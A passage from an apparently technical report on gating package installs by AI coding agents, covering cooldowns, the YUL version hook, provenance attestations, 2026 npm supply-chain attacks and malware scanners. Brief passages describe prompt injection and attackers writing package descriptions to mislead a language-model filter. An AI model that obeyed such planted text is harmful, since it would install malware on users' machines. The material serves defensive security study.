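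A registry could make the review period fairer by delaying releases for everyone. A commenter on *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* imagined a registry that gives each new release only to security scanners at first and makes it public once they clear it. Nobody would have to be an early victim, but attackers who could evade the scanners would still get through.

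### Urgent security fixes

A cooldown also delays security fixes. Willison notes that when a new version fixes a known vulnerability, attackers could exploit that vulnerability during the wait. Vulnerabilities are also far more common than malicious releases. One commenter in the discussion of Woodruff's post guesses that there are 100,000 published vulnerabilities a year, compared with about ten compromised packages, but admits to having no good figures and considers the rarer attacks more severe.

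Most tools handle this with exemptions. Dependabot skips the wait for security updates and switches off the cooldown in pnpm and Yarn for them. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the cooldown for a package if the version in the lockfile has a published security advisory.

An attacker can try to use the same shortcut. insanitybit describes someone who takes over a package, publishes a malicious version and then reports a vulnerability in the previous one, so that update tools treat the malware as an urgent fix. On GitHub, a maintainer has to approve the advisory, which stops an outsider but not an attacker who controls the maintainer's account. In the discussion of Woodruff's post, a developer of Renovate, another update service, suggested that the update service propose the fix at once but the package manager still block it until someone explicitly allows it.

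Exemptions from the wait are safer when they are narrow, because exempting a whole package also exempts any later malicious release. Under Cargo's planned approach, developers request the exact version they want and the lockfile records it, so nobody has to maintain a list of exemptions. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* recommends exempting a company's internal packages, because they are unlikely to contain malware and a week's wait would frustrate colleagues.

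### Which date counts

A cooldown is only as reliable as the date it uses. On npm and PyPI, the registry records when it received each version, and the publisher can't choose that date. Software that comes directly from a Git repository can have several dates. For GitHub Actions, Nesbitt found that Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind a version tag. If a maintainer made the commit 100 days ago but released it yesterday, the release passes a seven-day cooldown. Git also lets whoever makes a commit set its date, so an attacker could make new code look old.

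Some registries don't provide release dates. Semgrep had to exempt one registry's packages until the registry began supplying upload times. A hard gate should refuse a version without a date, because otherwise that version would bypass the waiting rule. Renovate likewise doesn't open a pull request for a version if it can't determine when that version was released.

A fixed cutoff date in the configuration helps reproduce old results, because an installer that runs the same command six months later still ignores everything published after that date. However, it also blocks every later security fix. A duration such as seven days instead moves the cutoff forward each day.

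### YUL and the demand for the latest version

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a hook that enforces nearly the opposite rule. It blocks any exact version or version range that excludes the latest release, and for an outdated version it gives the agent the release to use instead. It also blocks package names that do not exist, such as `numpyfast`.

This worked well in their tests of 60 programming tasks, each run three times. Claude Opus 5.5 initially chose an outdated version in 42 runs and switched to the latest release in 39 of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash switched in 52 of its 54 such runs. In the other two, it treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to manipulate a model) because the suggested versions were newer than its training data. The tests measured how current the versions were and did not include malicious releases.

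YUL conflicts with a cooldown whenever the latest release is too young. Suppose the latest version of NumPy, 2.5.4, is two days old, version 2.5.3 is a month old, and the project has a strict seven-day cooldown:

- If the agent requests exactly 2.5.3, YUL blocks it and suggests 2.5.4.
- If the agent requests exactly 2.5.4, the cooldown refuses it.
- If the agent requests 2.5 or later, YUL accepts the range because it includes 2.5.4, and the installer picks 2.5.3. Both rules are satisfied.

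YUL can entirely remove the protection of a loose cooldown. It directs the agent to an exact version that may be only an hour old, and an installer with pnpm's default settings accepts that version because no older version matches.

The conflict will be common for packages with frequent releases. If a package has a new release every r days, its latest version is too new to pass a cooldown of d days for a fraction d/r of the time, up to 100%. With a seven-day cooldown, the latest version is too new about 23% of the time for a package released every 30 days, and all of the time for one released weekly.

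The two rules can be reconciled by changing what YUL treats as the latest version. Instead of the newest release, it could require the newest stable release that has passed the cooldown, which is 2.5.3 in the example. Sharma and colleagues neither propose nor test this change, but it would keep most of YUL's benefit. The outdated versions in their tests were often far behind, such as version 4 of a GitHub Action whose latest release was 7.0.1. A combined gate could work like this:

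1. If the package is less than 90 days old, ask a person to approve it.
2. Find the newest stable version that is at least seven days old. If there isn't one, install nothing.
3. If that version has a known vulnerability that a younger version fixes, ask a person to approve the exact younger version.
4. Otherwise accept only the version from step 2, and name it in the message to the agent.

The gate also needs a way to approve older versions for compatibility. In some tests, agents chose an old Kotlin release because the project had to run on an old version of Java. The hook and the installer must also use the same waiting period. If the hook waits three days and the installer seven, the hook can require a version that the installer blocks.

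## Requiring proof of where a package was built

A cooldown delays every new release, whether the project's own build system published it or an attacker uploaded it with a stolen password. A gate can distinguish between the two if the package has a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source repository and build process produced the file.

### Why a stolen password is no longer enough

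Maintainers have traditionally published packages with a token, which is a password for programs. The registry accepts the token from any machine, so anyone who steals it can publish malware under the package's name. Akeyless' *npm Just Killed the Skeleton Key* describes a 2026 attack in which one stolen npm token was used to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes.

A gate can require a valid statement that the project's build system made the library from its public repository. Someone who steals the project's upload token can upload a file but can't produce that statement. To pass the gate, the thief must also change the project's code or take control of its build, which usually leaves public traces, such as a commit or a build log, that maintainers and researchers can find.

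Attestations also help expose lookalike packages. An attacker can link to a famous repository on a package's page but can't obtain an attestation from that repository. SLSA (2026) also describes attestations as effective against dependency confusion, because an attacker who copies a package's name can't show that the genuine source produced the copy.

### How a build signs a package

On npm, a project that uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, publishes a signed package as follows:

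1. The maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file may publish the package. A workflow is a file of build instructions stored in the repository.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names the repository, the workflow and the branch.
3. npm checks GitHub's signature and compares the token with the maintainer's settings. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
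4. The build creates a temporary signing key and shows an identity token to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the key to the workflow.
5. The build signs the statement, Sigstore's public log records the signature, and the build discards the key.
6. npm publishes the package together with the attestation.

Steps 1 to 3, known as trusted publishing, control who can upload a release. The signing in steps 4 to 6 leaves evidence that an installer can check later.

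GitHub (2025) announced that, with trusted publishing, npm would accept releases only from the authorised workflow. But according to npm's current documentation, ordinary tokens also work until the maintainer turns them off, so an attacker could still publish with a stolen one. Until the maintainer does this, a gate can protect its own users by refusing releases without an attestation.

The signed statement identifies:

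- the package file, by name and hash
- the repository and the exact commit
- the workflow file, and the branch or tag it ran on
- the build service

PyPI follows a standard called PEP 740 and accepts two types of attestation for each file. According to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026), a Publish attestation identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded the file, and a build provenance attestation links the file to its source commit and build instructions.

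A verifier should make four checks:

1. The hash in the statement matches the downloaded file.
2. The signature is valid, and the certificate came from Sigstore.
3. The public log contains the signature.
4. The repository, workflow and branch are the ones expected for this package.

For the fourth check, somebody has to decide in advance which repository should build the package, because the attestation can't supply that information. The `npm audit signatures` command verifies attestations, but it examines packages that are already installed. A gate has to verify attestations before any install script runs.

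The gate must also check the specific file the installer will use. PyPI warns about releases in which only some files have attestations. Until July 2026, an attacker with a stolen token could add an unsigned file to an old, signed release, and a cooldown based on the release's original date would not have blocked it. PyPI now rejects files uploaded more than 14 days after the release.

### The SLSA build levels

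SLSA, the project whose security guidelines came up earlier, grades how hard it is to falsify a statement about a build:

- Level 1: the package comes with a description of its build, which anyone could forge.
- Level 2: a hosted build service creates and signs the description.
- Level 3: the service also isolates builds, so that no build can alter another or reach the signing key.

npm's built-in attestations reach Level 2. A higher level makes the statement more reliable, but no level judges whether the source code is safe.

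### A true statement about a malicious package

An attacker could register the invented name `numpyfast` on PyPI, create a public repository with the same name and set up trusted publishing. GitHub then builds the malware, Sigstore signs the statement, and PyPI displays a complete set of attestations. Everything in the statement is true, including that the file comes from the attacker's repository, and the first three checks succeed.

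npm adds a small obstacle. A developer who posts as Boshen complained that the first release of any new npm package requires a token, so a new name starts without a trusted publisher. The attacker can get around this by publishing an empty first version and then a signed second one.

Only the fourth check can refuse `numpyfast`, and it works only if the gate has an expected repository to compare with, which it lacks for a new package. The gate can't take the expected repository from the package's page, because the attacker wrote that page. Somebody has to decide whether the repository is the right one, which is the same decision that an approved list requires.

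### Three rules for a gate

A gate could require any valid attestation, or one from a repository that somebody has approved for that package. A more lenient "no loss" rule blocks a version that lacks an attestation only if an earlier version had one.

| What the agent requests | Any attestation | Approved repository | No loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented name, signed from the attacker's repository | Admits | Refuses | Admits |
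| An invented name without an attestation | Refuses | Refuses | Admits |
| A malicious version uploaded with a stolen token, after signed versions | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A malicious version signed from a repository that the thief added | Admits | Refuses | Admits |
| A malicious version from the project's own build | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| A genuine package that has never had attestations | Refuses | Refuses | Admits |

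The fourth row describes a thief who has taken over a maintainer's npm account, not just a token. npm allows up to ten trusted publishers per package, so the thief could add another repository as a trusted publisher unless npm's two-factor check stops them. Adventures in Nodeland reports that the attacker behind the malicious axios releases hijacked the maintainer's logged-in browser sessions and so looked like the maintainer to npm.

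pnpm offers the no-loss rule as an optional setting, `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, which stops an installation if an earlier release had stronger evidence of its origin. The reasoning is that a project that has automated its releases rarely goes back to uploading them by hand. GitHub notes that the developer community already treats the loss of trusted publishing as a reason to check whether someone has stolen a maintainer's credentials.

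PyPI also shows a warning on a project's web page when the project stops providing attestations or when a release comes from a different repository or workflow. An agent that runs `pip install` never opens that page. Such changes can also be innocent, as when a project renames its organisation or moves its builds to CircleCI, a build service for which npm does not yet generate attestations.

The no-loss rule is the weakest of the three against slopsquatting, because a new package name has no earlier attestation to lose. It is useful against compromised releases because it rarely interrupts legitimate work.

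### What a strict rule would refuse

npm's documentation gives no count of packages with attestations. For PyPI, Help Net Security reports only that attestations are commonly missing from older releases and from projects that haven't set up trusted publishing. The effect of requiring one for every package can still be calculated for different levels of adoption.

If a share p of packages has attestations and a project installs n packages, the gate blocks (1 − p) × n of them on average. If each package's chance of having an attestation is independent of the others, the chance that the gate blocks none is pⁿ. Arafat's averages, described earlier, put n at about 84 for an npm project and 10 for a PyPI project.

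| Share with attestations | npm: average refused | npm: chance that none is refused | PyPI: average refused | PyPI: chance that none is refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 | Practically zero | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8 | 0.01% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 43% | 0.1 | 90% |

The real chance of a clean installation is probably somewhat higher, because one maintainer often publishes several packages in the same project and sets them up together. But even at 90% adoption, the average npm project would need about eight exceptions, and somebody would have to review each one.

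Agents add to the work by installing many packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom Security, which monitors these installations for its customers, found agents installing close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. If 90% of those packages had proof of where they were built, requiring it would lead to about 35 refusals a month before counting transitive dependencies, though many would be for the same packages.

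After several attacks in 2025, GitHub stopped waiting for maintainers to adopt trusted publishing in their own time and urged them to switch (*Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*). npm then revoked its older tokens and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days (OpenJS Foundation). Socket (2026) reports that maintainers can now set up trusted publishing for many packages at once. Since September 2026, a package can also have several trusted publishers, so maintainers no longer need to keep a token for test releases (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

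Adoption can't reach 100% under npm's current rules. npm doesn't generate attestations for packages built from private repositories, and it doesn't support trusted publishing from a company's own build machines. Old versions that nobody will rebuild also remain unsigned.

### Malware with valid attestations

In 2026, attackers repeatedly published malware through the genuine build systems of established projects. The malicious releases had valid attestations because they came from the projects' own workflows.

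On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA's analysis describes three steps:

1. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the repository's own privileges. The attacker opened a pull request that contained malicious code.
2. That code planted files in a build cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow later reused.
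3. During a release, the planted code took the identity token from the build machine's memory and published directly to npm.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a gate that checked for all three would still have admitted all 84 files. The attack contradicts npm's documentation, which says these identity tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". According to Appwrite, which cites TanStack's report, code inside the release workflow obtained the publishing credential without a stolen npm token.

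Several news reports described the packages as having valid Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project disputes this, because npm's attestations reach only Level 2 and GitHub's build service did not isolate TanStack's builds from each other. It argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented the attack by keeping the planted files out of the release build. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but Level 3 does forbid shared caches. The attack is therefore evidence against relying on Level 2, and it leaves Level 3 largely untested.

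On 1 June, attackers published more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's `@redhat-cloud-services` scope, according to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026). They used a compromised maintainer account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, which the main branch's protection did not cover. Proulx explains that npm checked the workflow file's name but accepted the file from any branch. The attestations recorded the temporary branches, but nobody checked them.

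A gate with a stricter identity check could have stopped this attack by refusing packages released from any branch other than Red Hat's usual one. Maintainers can also add this restriction themselves. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends npm's optional environment setting, which lets GitHub limit publishing to chosen branches.

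But a branch check doesn't stop an attacker who can change the main branch. On 4 August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and pushed malicious code to main. SC Media's commentary column *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the poisoned releases had valid attestations. The malware stole publishing tokens from build machines and used them to infect more than 1,280 other packages within hours.

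Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* summarises the security company CloudSEK's investigation of a smaller attack in September, on the npm package `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. The attacker, who could already push to the main branch, changed three lines so that every push started the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow to publish unattended. The malicious release had a valid attestation that named the attacker's commit. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm, because the attacker had used a stolen key to do only what its owner could do.

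Attestations still have value despite these attacks. Nobody forged a signature, and the recorded commit helped investigators trace the September release. But the attacks weaken the argument that an attacker needs much more than a stolen password, because the password to a GitHub account that can change the release branch may be enough.

### Checks beyond the attestation

Other checks could have caught these releases. Both TanStack workflow runs that published malware failed on a test, so SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes a package. CloudSEK recommends an alert when someone changes what triggers a release workflow. Maintainers could use either alert, but a gate would have to look up the workflow run or the commit, because standard attestation verifiers don't.

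An independent rebuild protects better against a compromised build. Somebody else builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the result with the published file. This comparison would reveal malware that entered through TanStack's cache, provided the package normally builds to an identical file each time. It would not reveal the keyv malware, because that was in the source code.

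SLSA also proposes an attestation to address malicious source code, which records whether a commit went through the project's required review. A gate could then refuse a release if someone had pushed its code straight to the main branch. This works only if projects require reviews and publish the evidence, which a volunteer working alone can hardly do.

npm also lets maintainers restrict a workflow to staged publishing. The workflow can then upload a release, but npm doesn't make it public until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A stolen identity token would no longer be enough to publish. Only the maintainer can turn this on, however, so a company that installs the package can't rely on it.

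### The October 2026 npm flaw

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that an attacker could publish new versions of another person's npm package without stealing credentials. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

The cause was that npm identified each repository by its name, such as `alice/parser`, which it stored when a maintainer set up trusted publishing. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm did not check them. If Alice renamed her account, someone else could register `alice`, create a repository called `parser` and add a workflow file with the expected filename. npm would then let that workflow publish Alice's package.

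The flaw affected only repositories that had never published a version of the package to npm, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). After the first successful release, npm used the permanent number. The typical victim would therefore be a maintainer who had set up trusted publishing, never used it, and later renamed, moved or deleted the repository.

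GitHub, which owns npm, told Help Net Security that unused configurations now expire 48 hours after creation and can no longer authorise a release. The first successful release links the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't explain in its statement whether this link also applies to configurations used to publish packages before the change. Bloom researcher Golan Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Bloom says that npm's connection to GitLab, a rival code host, has the same weakness.

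Boost Security credits Tal Skverer with first disclosing the problem of reused repository names in February 2025. GitHub later added the owner's permanent number to the owner's name in its identity tokens, joining the two with a hyphen. Someone could then have registered an organisation called `acme-123` to impersonate the organisation `acme` with the number 123. GitHub withdrew the feature within about a day and replaced the hyphen with an @ sign.

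A release published through the October flaw would have had a valid attestation from the attacker's repository, so both the no-loss rule and a rule that accepts any attestation would have admitted it. The approved-repository rule's result would have depended on where the gate got the approved repository's name. If the gate had copied the name from an earlier attestation, it would have refused the release, because the vulnerable repository had never published one. If it had copied `alice/parser` from the package's page, the name would have matched and the gate would have admitted the release.

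### What the gate should record

When somebody approves a package, the gate should therefore store more than the repository's name. It can also record the permanent ID numbers of the repository and its owner, the workflow file, and the branch or tags from which the project releases. Sigstore's certificates contain the information needed to check a release against this record. The ID numbers stay the same when a project is renamed, so using them avoids false alarms.

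For each later version, the gate would then work like this:

1. If the attestation is valid and matches the record, continue to the other rules.
2. If the attestation is missing or names a different repository, workflow or branch, refuse the version until a person approves the change.
3. If the package has never had an attestation, rely on the approved list and the waiting periods.

A valid attestation shouldn't exempt a release from the cooldown. The malicious `dforge-mcp` release passed every signature check, and it probably would have matched the record above too, since the attacker used the usual repository and branch. That version was the latest for less than 36 minutes, so an agent that had to wait a day would have avoided it.

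## Scoring reputation and scanning package contents

Many harmless packages have no attestation, aren't on a company's approved list and appeared only a few weeks ago. The gates described so far would block such packages or send them to a person for review. A scoring gate instead estimates how suspicious each package is and blocks only those that score above a threshold.

The case for scoring is that very few packages are malicious. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) ran a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or one in 1,000. *MalGuard* (2025) found 113 among 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI, or one in 570. Both counts leave out any malware the detectors missed, but they suggest that an approval queue consists almost entirely of harmless packages.

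If a score wrongly flagged 2% of the 210 packages in the earlier allowlist estimate, somebody would have to review only about four of them, which would take an hour instead of more than 50.

### From signals to a block

Reputation scores use information that a registry or code host publishes about a package:

- Downloads and dependants (other packages that require this one) show how many people already rely on it.
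- The maintainer's history shows whether the publisher has released anything else.
- A linked repository lets others inspect the source code.
- Similarity to a popular name suggests typosquatting.

Most scores also count a recent first release as suspicious, whereas a package-age rule refuses every young package.

The gate adds up the weights of the warning signs a package shows and blocks the package if the total reaches a threshold. For example, it might give 2 points for few downloads, 1 for a publisher with no other packages, 2 for no linked repository and 3 for a name close to a popular one, with a threshold of 5. It would then block both a new publisher's misspelling of `requests` that links to the real project's repository, which scores 6, and an honest author's first library with no linked repository, which scores 5.

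Raising the threshold to 6 would admit the legitimate library and still block the misspelled package. But a package that an attacker registers under an invented name would also pass, scoring only 3, if the name resembles nothing popular and the package links to any repository. A malicious version of a popular library such as LiteLLM scores 0 because the library's downloads, maintainer and repository are all genuine.

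### Tests of three scoring systems

*Names Can Hurt* tested a detector with two layers. The first looks up the package's name on PyPI. If the name exists, the second, a classifier trained on labelled examples, decides whether the package looks genuine. The classifier uses eight features of the name, such as its length and its distance from the names of 15,000 leading packages. It also uses two features from the registry, the number of maintainers and whether there is a GitHub link.

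The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of bad names caught with the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 across seven language models. But each model's test contained only 2 to 12 bad names. A simple rule that flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link did just as well, scoring at least 0.96 for every model.

This approach has some value even without an attacker. The classifier flagged `camelot` and `tabula`, the two wrong packages for PDF tables that a registry lookup accepts. But the study did not establish whether any of the registered packages the classifier flagged were malicious, and it did not test attackers who fake their metadata, which they can do for free by adding a GitHub link.

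*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* describes a detector that estimates the probability that an imported package is hallucinated. A name missing from PyPI gets 98%. A registered package first released less than 180 days ago gets 40% if it has only one release, 30% if its author field is empty, and 25% if its summary is empty or a single word. If several of these rules match, the detector uses the highest figure rather than combining them, because they all depend partly on the package being new. A company could block anything above 90% and send anything else above 20% to a person for review.

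The researchers tested it on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. None of the 1,134 pieces written for ordinary benchmark tasks imported a package missing from PyPI. The other 600 were written for prompts that asked for obscure or invented libraries. Over the whole set, the registry rules caught 88.1% of the missing names, and 95.6% of their flags were correct.

The metadata rules added ten flags, all for two registered packages, `pyzenith` and `chartcraft`. The study counts these as false alarms because it treats any name on PyPI as genuine, and it does not claim that either package is malicious. It therefore shows that the rules can flag a young package, but not how often such a package is dangerous.

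The researchers chose the 30% and the other metadata figures by judgement, and the detector is meant to correct them as people review its flags. For the empty-author rule, the probability after k harmless packages in a row is 3/(10 + k). After six, it falls to 19%, which is below the suggested threshold for review, and the gate stops flagging such packages for review. If malicious packages are as rare as one in 1,000, this would happen almost immediately.

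The third system has been in commercial use. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, describe a detector for lookalike names in six registries, which they developed with a security company. One of the researchers works for Socket. ConfuGuard works in three steps:

1. It treats packages above a popularity threshold as trusted. For npm and PyPI, the threshold is 5,000 downloads a week.
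2. It compares other packages with the trusted ones and flags names that are up to two characters apart or close in meaning.
3. It applies rules to remove harmless matches. Shared maintainers, a different purpose or more than five versions all count in a package's favour.

ConfuGuard caught 386 of 443 malicious packages (87%) from earlier research. The researchers report a false alarm rate of 13%, but their results list 72 false alarms among 463 harmless packages, which is 16%. On data from commercial use, ConfuGuard flagged 532 of 1,023 harmless packages (52%). That rate is probably too high for packages in general, because the data came from packages with suspicious names, and analysts had not fully reviewed some that might turn malicious later.

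Analysts reviewed 1,561 alerts and confirmed 301 as threats. Only 63 of these contained malware, and 230 had confusing names but no malicious code yet. The researchers did not test ConfuGuard on hallucinated package names. It would probably miss many of them, since few of the hallucinated names in the study by Spracklen and colleagues were near-misspellings.

### Reading the code and running it

A scanner examines what a package does, so it can catch a malicious version of a popular library that would pass a reputation check. Static scanners read the code without running it. The simplest ones look for suspicious functions or web addresses. GuardDog, a free tool from Datadog, also follows data through the program, for example from the variables that hold passwords to a function that sends data over the network. Behavioural scanners run the package in an isolated environment and record which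 files it opens and which servers it contacts.

Both kinds have trouble telling harmless packages from malicious ones because the two use the same functions. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `child_process.exec`, which runs a command on the user's machine. Build scripts need it, and so does malware that gives an attacker control of the machine. In 21.2% of the malicious packages in the study, the whole attack was in the install commands, with no malicious JavaScript in any file.

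Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious versions of npm packages and 7,288 popular, harmless packages. The table shows some of their results. The last column, calculated from those results, is the share of blocks that would be correct if one requested package in 1,000 were malicious.

| Tool | Malicious versions caught | Harmless packages flagged | Correct blocks at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
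| Packj, static | 98.7% | 86% | 0.1% |
| Packj, behavioural | 95.5% | 64% | 0.1% |
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GuardDog | 89.9% | 2.5% | 4% |
| GuardDog and IntelGuard must agree | 86.3% | 0.4% | 18% |
| SAP, decision tree | 65.6% | 0.07% | 49% |

Packj flags almost any use of a sensitive function, so it catches nearly all malicious packages but would also block most legitimate work. IntelGuard uses a language model to compare the code with known malware, drawn from more than 8,000 reports. SocketAI has the model judge the code without such examples. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, and their version caught only 44.4% of malicious packages using the same model as IntelGuard.

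The results may overstate GuardDog's performance, because the experts who checked the malicious packages looked at the places GuardDog and a second tool had marked. But according to Guo and colleagues, popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than random ones, so the tools might flag fewer ordinary packages. The study did not include rarely downloaded packages, which an agent's invented name is most likely to match.

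Detection rates also change as attackers change their methods. SAP's decision tree, trained on 102 examples, caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023, when malicious code had become simpler and looked more like ordinary code. GuardDog's rate recovered, which Guo and colleagues attribute to updated rules.

Most attackers have so far made little effort to hide. Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious versions, and they suggest that attackers don't bother because npm doesn't scan packages before publishing them. When Montaruli and colleagues automatically rewrote malicious Python packages without changing what they did, for instance by encoding web addresses, the rewritten packages got past several leading detectors 87% of the time. If more companies use scans to block packages, more attackers will have a reason to disguise theirs.

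### How a package firewall uses the results

A package firewall is a registry proxy that checks scan results before it hands over a file:

1. The installer requests a particular version.
2. The firewall looks up the file's hash in its record of earlier scans.
3. If a scan or a person has found malware in that file, the firewall refuses it.
4. If the file passed its scan, the firewall supplies it.
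5. If nobody has scanned the file, the firewall either holds the request until a scan finishes or supplies the file and scans it afterwards.

Like any registry proxy, the firewall also covers transitive dependencies. The fifth step determines whether the firewall is a hard gate. If it serves unscanned files, the first customer to request a new malicious version will get it.

Holding each request for a scan delays installation. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package and their version of SocketAI took 146 seconds. An average npm project has about 84 packages, so scanning them one after another would take 3.6 minutes with GuardDog and 3.4 hours with SocketAI. A firewall avoids most of this delay by storing results and scanning new versions as they appear. It can also run a fast scanner on every package and a slower one only on those the first scanner flags, as Guo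 and colleagues suggest.

### Why most blocks would be mistakes

Suppose agents request 100,000 packages, one in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of the malicious ones but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It then makes:

- 100 × 0.95 = 95 correct blocks
- 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998 false blocks

Only 95 of the 2,093 blocks are correct, or about 4.5%. For each malicious package it stops, the gate blocks 21 harmless ones.

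This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because far too many of their packages are malicious. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, 98% of IntelGuard's flags were correct, but nearly half of the packages were malicious. If one package in 1,000 were malicious, the share of correct flags would drop to 6%. The share was similarly low in ConfuGuard's commercial data, where about 4% of the alerts that analysts reviewed involved malware.

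The share of requests that are malicious is probably below one in 1,000, because that figure describes new packages on PyPI and agents mostly request popular libraries. If the share is one in 10,000, the same detector makes 210 false blocks for each correct one.

One remedy is to score only packages that are new to the organisation. Suppose these account for 10,000 of the 100,000 requests. The result depends on how many of the 100 malicious packages are among them:

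| Requests that the gate scores | Malicious among them | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 new packages | 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10,000 new packages | 50 | 48 | 199 | 19% |
| 10,000 new packages | 10 | 10 | 200 | 4.5% |

If every attack uses an unfamiliar name, as slopsquatting usually does, the gate catches as many attacks as before with a tenth of the false blocks. In the third row, half of the attacks are compromised releases of packages the company already uses. The gate never scores those releases, so it stops fewer than half of all attacks. Skipping them matters little for reputation scores, which can't detect compromised releases anyway. Content scanners can detect them, so a company should scan every new version but calculate reputation only for new names.

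The other remedy is to flag fewer packages. If one in 1,000 packages is malicious and a detector catches 95% of those, it can flag only about 0.1% of harmless packages if half of its blocks are to be correct. Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and about 53% of its alerts on real uploads were correct. For *MalGuard* the figure was 78%, and 25 of its 31 false alarms were packages that people had uploaded as tests. Neither study could count the malware that its detector missed, so we don't know how much malware goes undetected when false alarms are kept this low.

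PyPI began scanning for malware in 2020 but gave up two years later because of too many false alarms, according to Montaruli and colleagues. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites earlier research in which PyPI detectors flagged 15 to 30% of harmless packages and produced more than 4,000 false alerts a week. It warns that security teams respond by switching such tools off or relaxing their settings.

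### Popular, new and dormant packages

Attackers can inflate download counts. A script that downloads a package every two minutes produces about 5,000 downloads a week, enough to reach ConfuGuard's threshold if the registry counts them all. The package then joins the trusted list, and ConfuGuard compares it only with packages that have at least ten times as many downloads. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and remove a package from the list if analysts find it suspicious. Attackers can also inflate other measures of popularity. They can publish packages that depend on their own to raise its number of dependents, and Jiang and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues (2024) on 4.5 million suspected fake stars on GitHub.

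Downloads can also rise without any fraud. Each time an agent installs a package under an invented name, the package's download count goes up, so a repeated mistake makes the package look more trustworthy to the next agent. The obsolete package `sklearn`, which many developers apparently install by mistake, would easily pass any popularity threshold. The effect is probably still small for most invented names; `react-codeshift`, for example, gets only a handful of downloads a day.

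A new package from an honest author can look malicious because, like an attacker's package, it has few downloads, no dependants and often a sparse description. *Names Can Hurt* acknowledges that its classifier would wrongly flag new packages for months. False alarms can also harm the author. ConfuGuard flagged a package that belonged to one of the security company's customers, who complained of damage to their reputation. The developers then added a list of exempt organisations.

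A package with an old name can look trustworthy even after an attacker takes it over, as `rpc-websocket` did. Attackers can also build up a history themselves. Jiang and colleagues found that in 32 of 240 npm attacks with confusing names (13.3%), the malware appeared at least five days after the first release. An attacker who waits 180 days avoids all three of the Bayesian detector's metadata rules, and one who publishes six harmless versions looks more legitimate under ConfuGuard's rules. A content scanner can still catch the malicious version when it appears.

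### Refuse the package or ask a person

A reputation score alone is too weak a reason to refuse a package, because most of the refusals would be mistakes and an attacker can easily improve the score. It can still identify the few packages that deserve a closer look. Montaruli and colleagues tried this at a multinational software company that used 1,596 packages. With the detector set to allow a 10% false alarm rate, it produced only 1.24 false alarms a day, which they estimate would take a few minutes to review.

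A gate could therefore treat the results differently according to the evidence:

1. If somebody has confirmed malware in this exact version, refuse it.
2. If a scanner flags the code, and tests on real uploads show that it flags no more than about 0.1% of harmless packages, refuse the version until a person overrules the scanner.
3. If the scanner is less accurate, or only the reputation score is bad, hold the installation and ask a person.
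4. If nothing looks suspicious, apply the other rules, including the cooldown.

The fourth step prevents a good score from counting as approval. The gate should also store each result with the package version it describes, because download counts change daily and a language model may classify the same code differently on a second run.

With the detector from the example, a reviewer sees about 21 harmless packages for each malicious one and may start approving requests out of habit. Each request should therefore give reasons for the score that the reviewer can check, such as "first release 12 days ago, no source repository, name close to `requests`", instead of only a score such as 0.57.

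The agent that requested the package should not make this decision, because it would consult a description written by the publisher. A language model inside the gate has the same weakness. ConfuGuard uses a model to filter out harmless packages, and Jiang and colleagues warn that attackers could write package descriptions to mislead it.

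## Checking lockfile changes before they are merged

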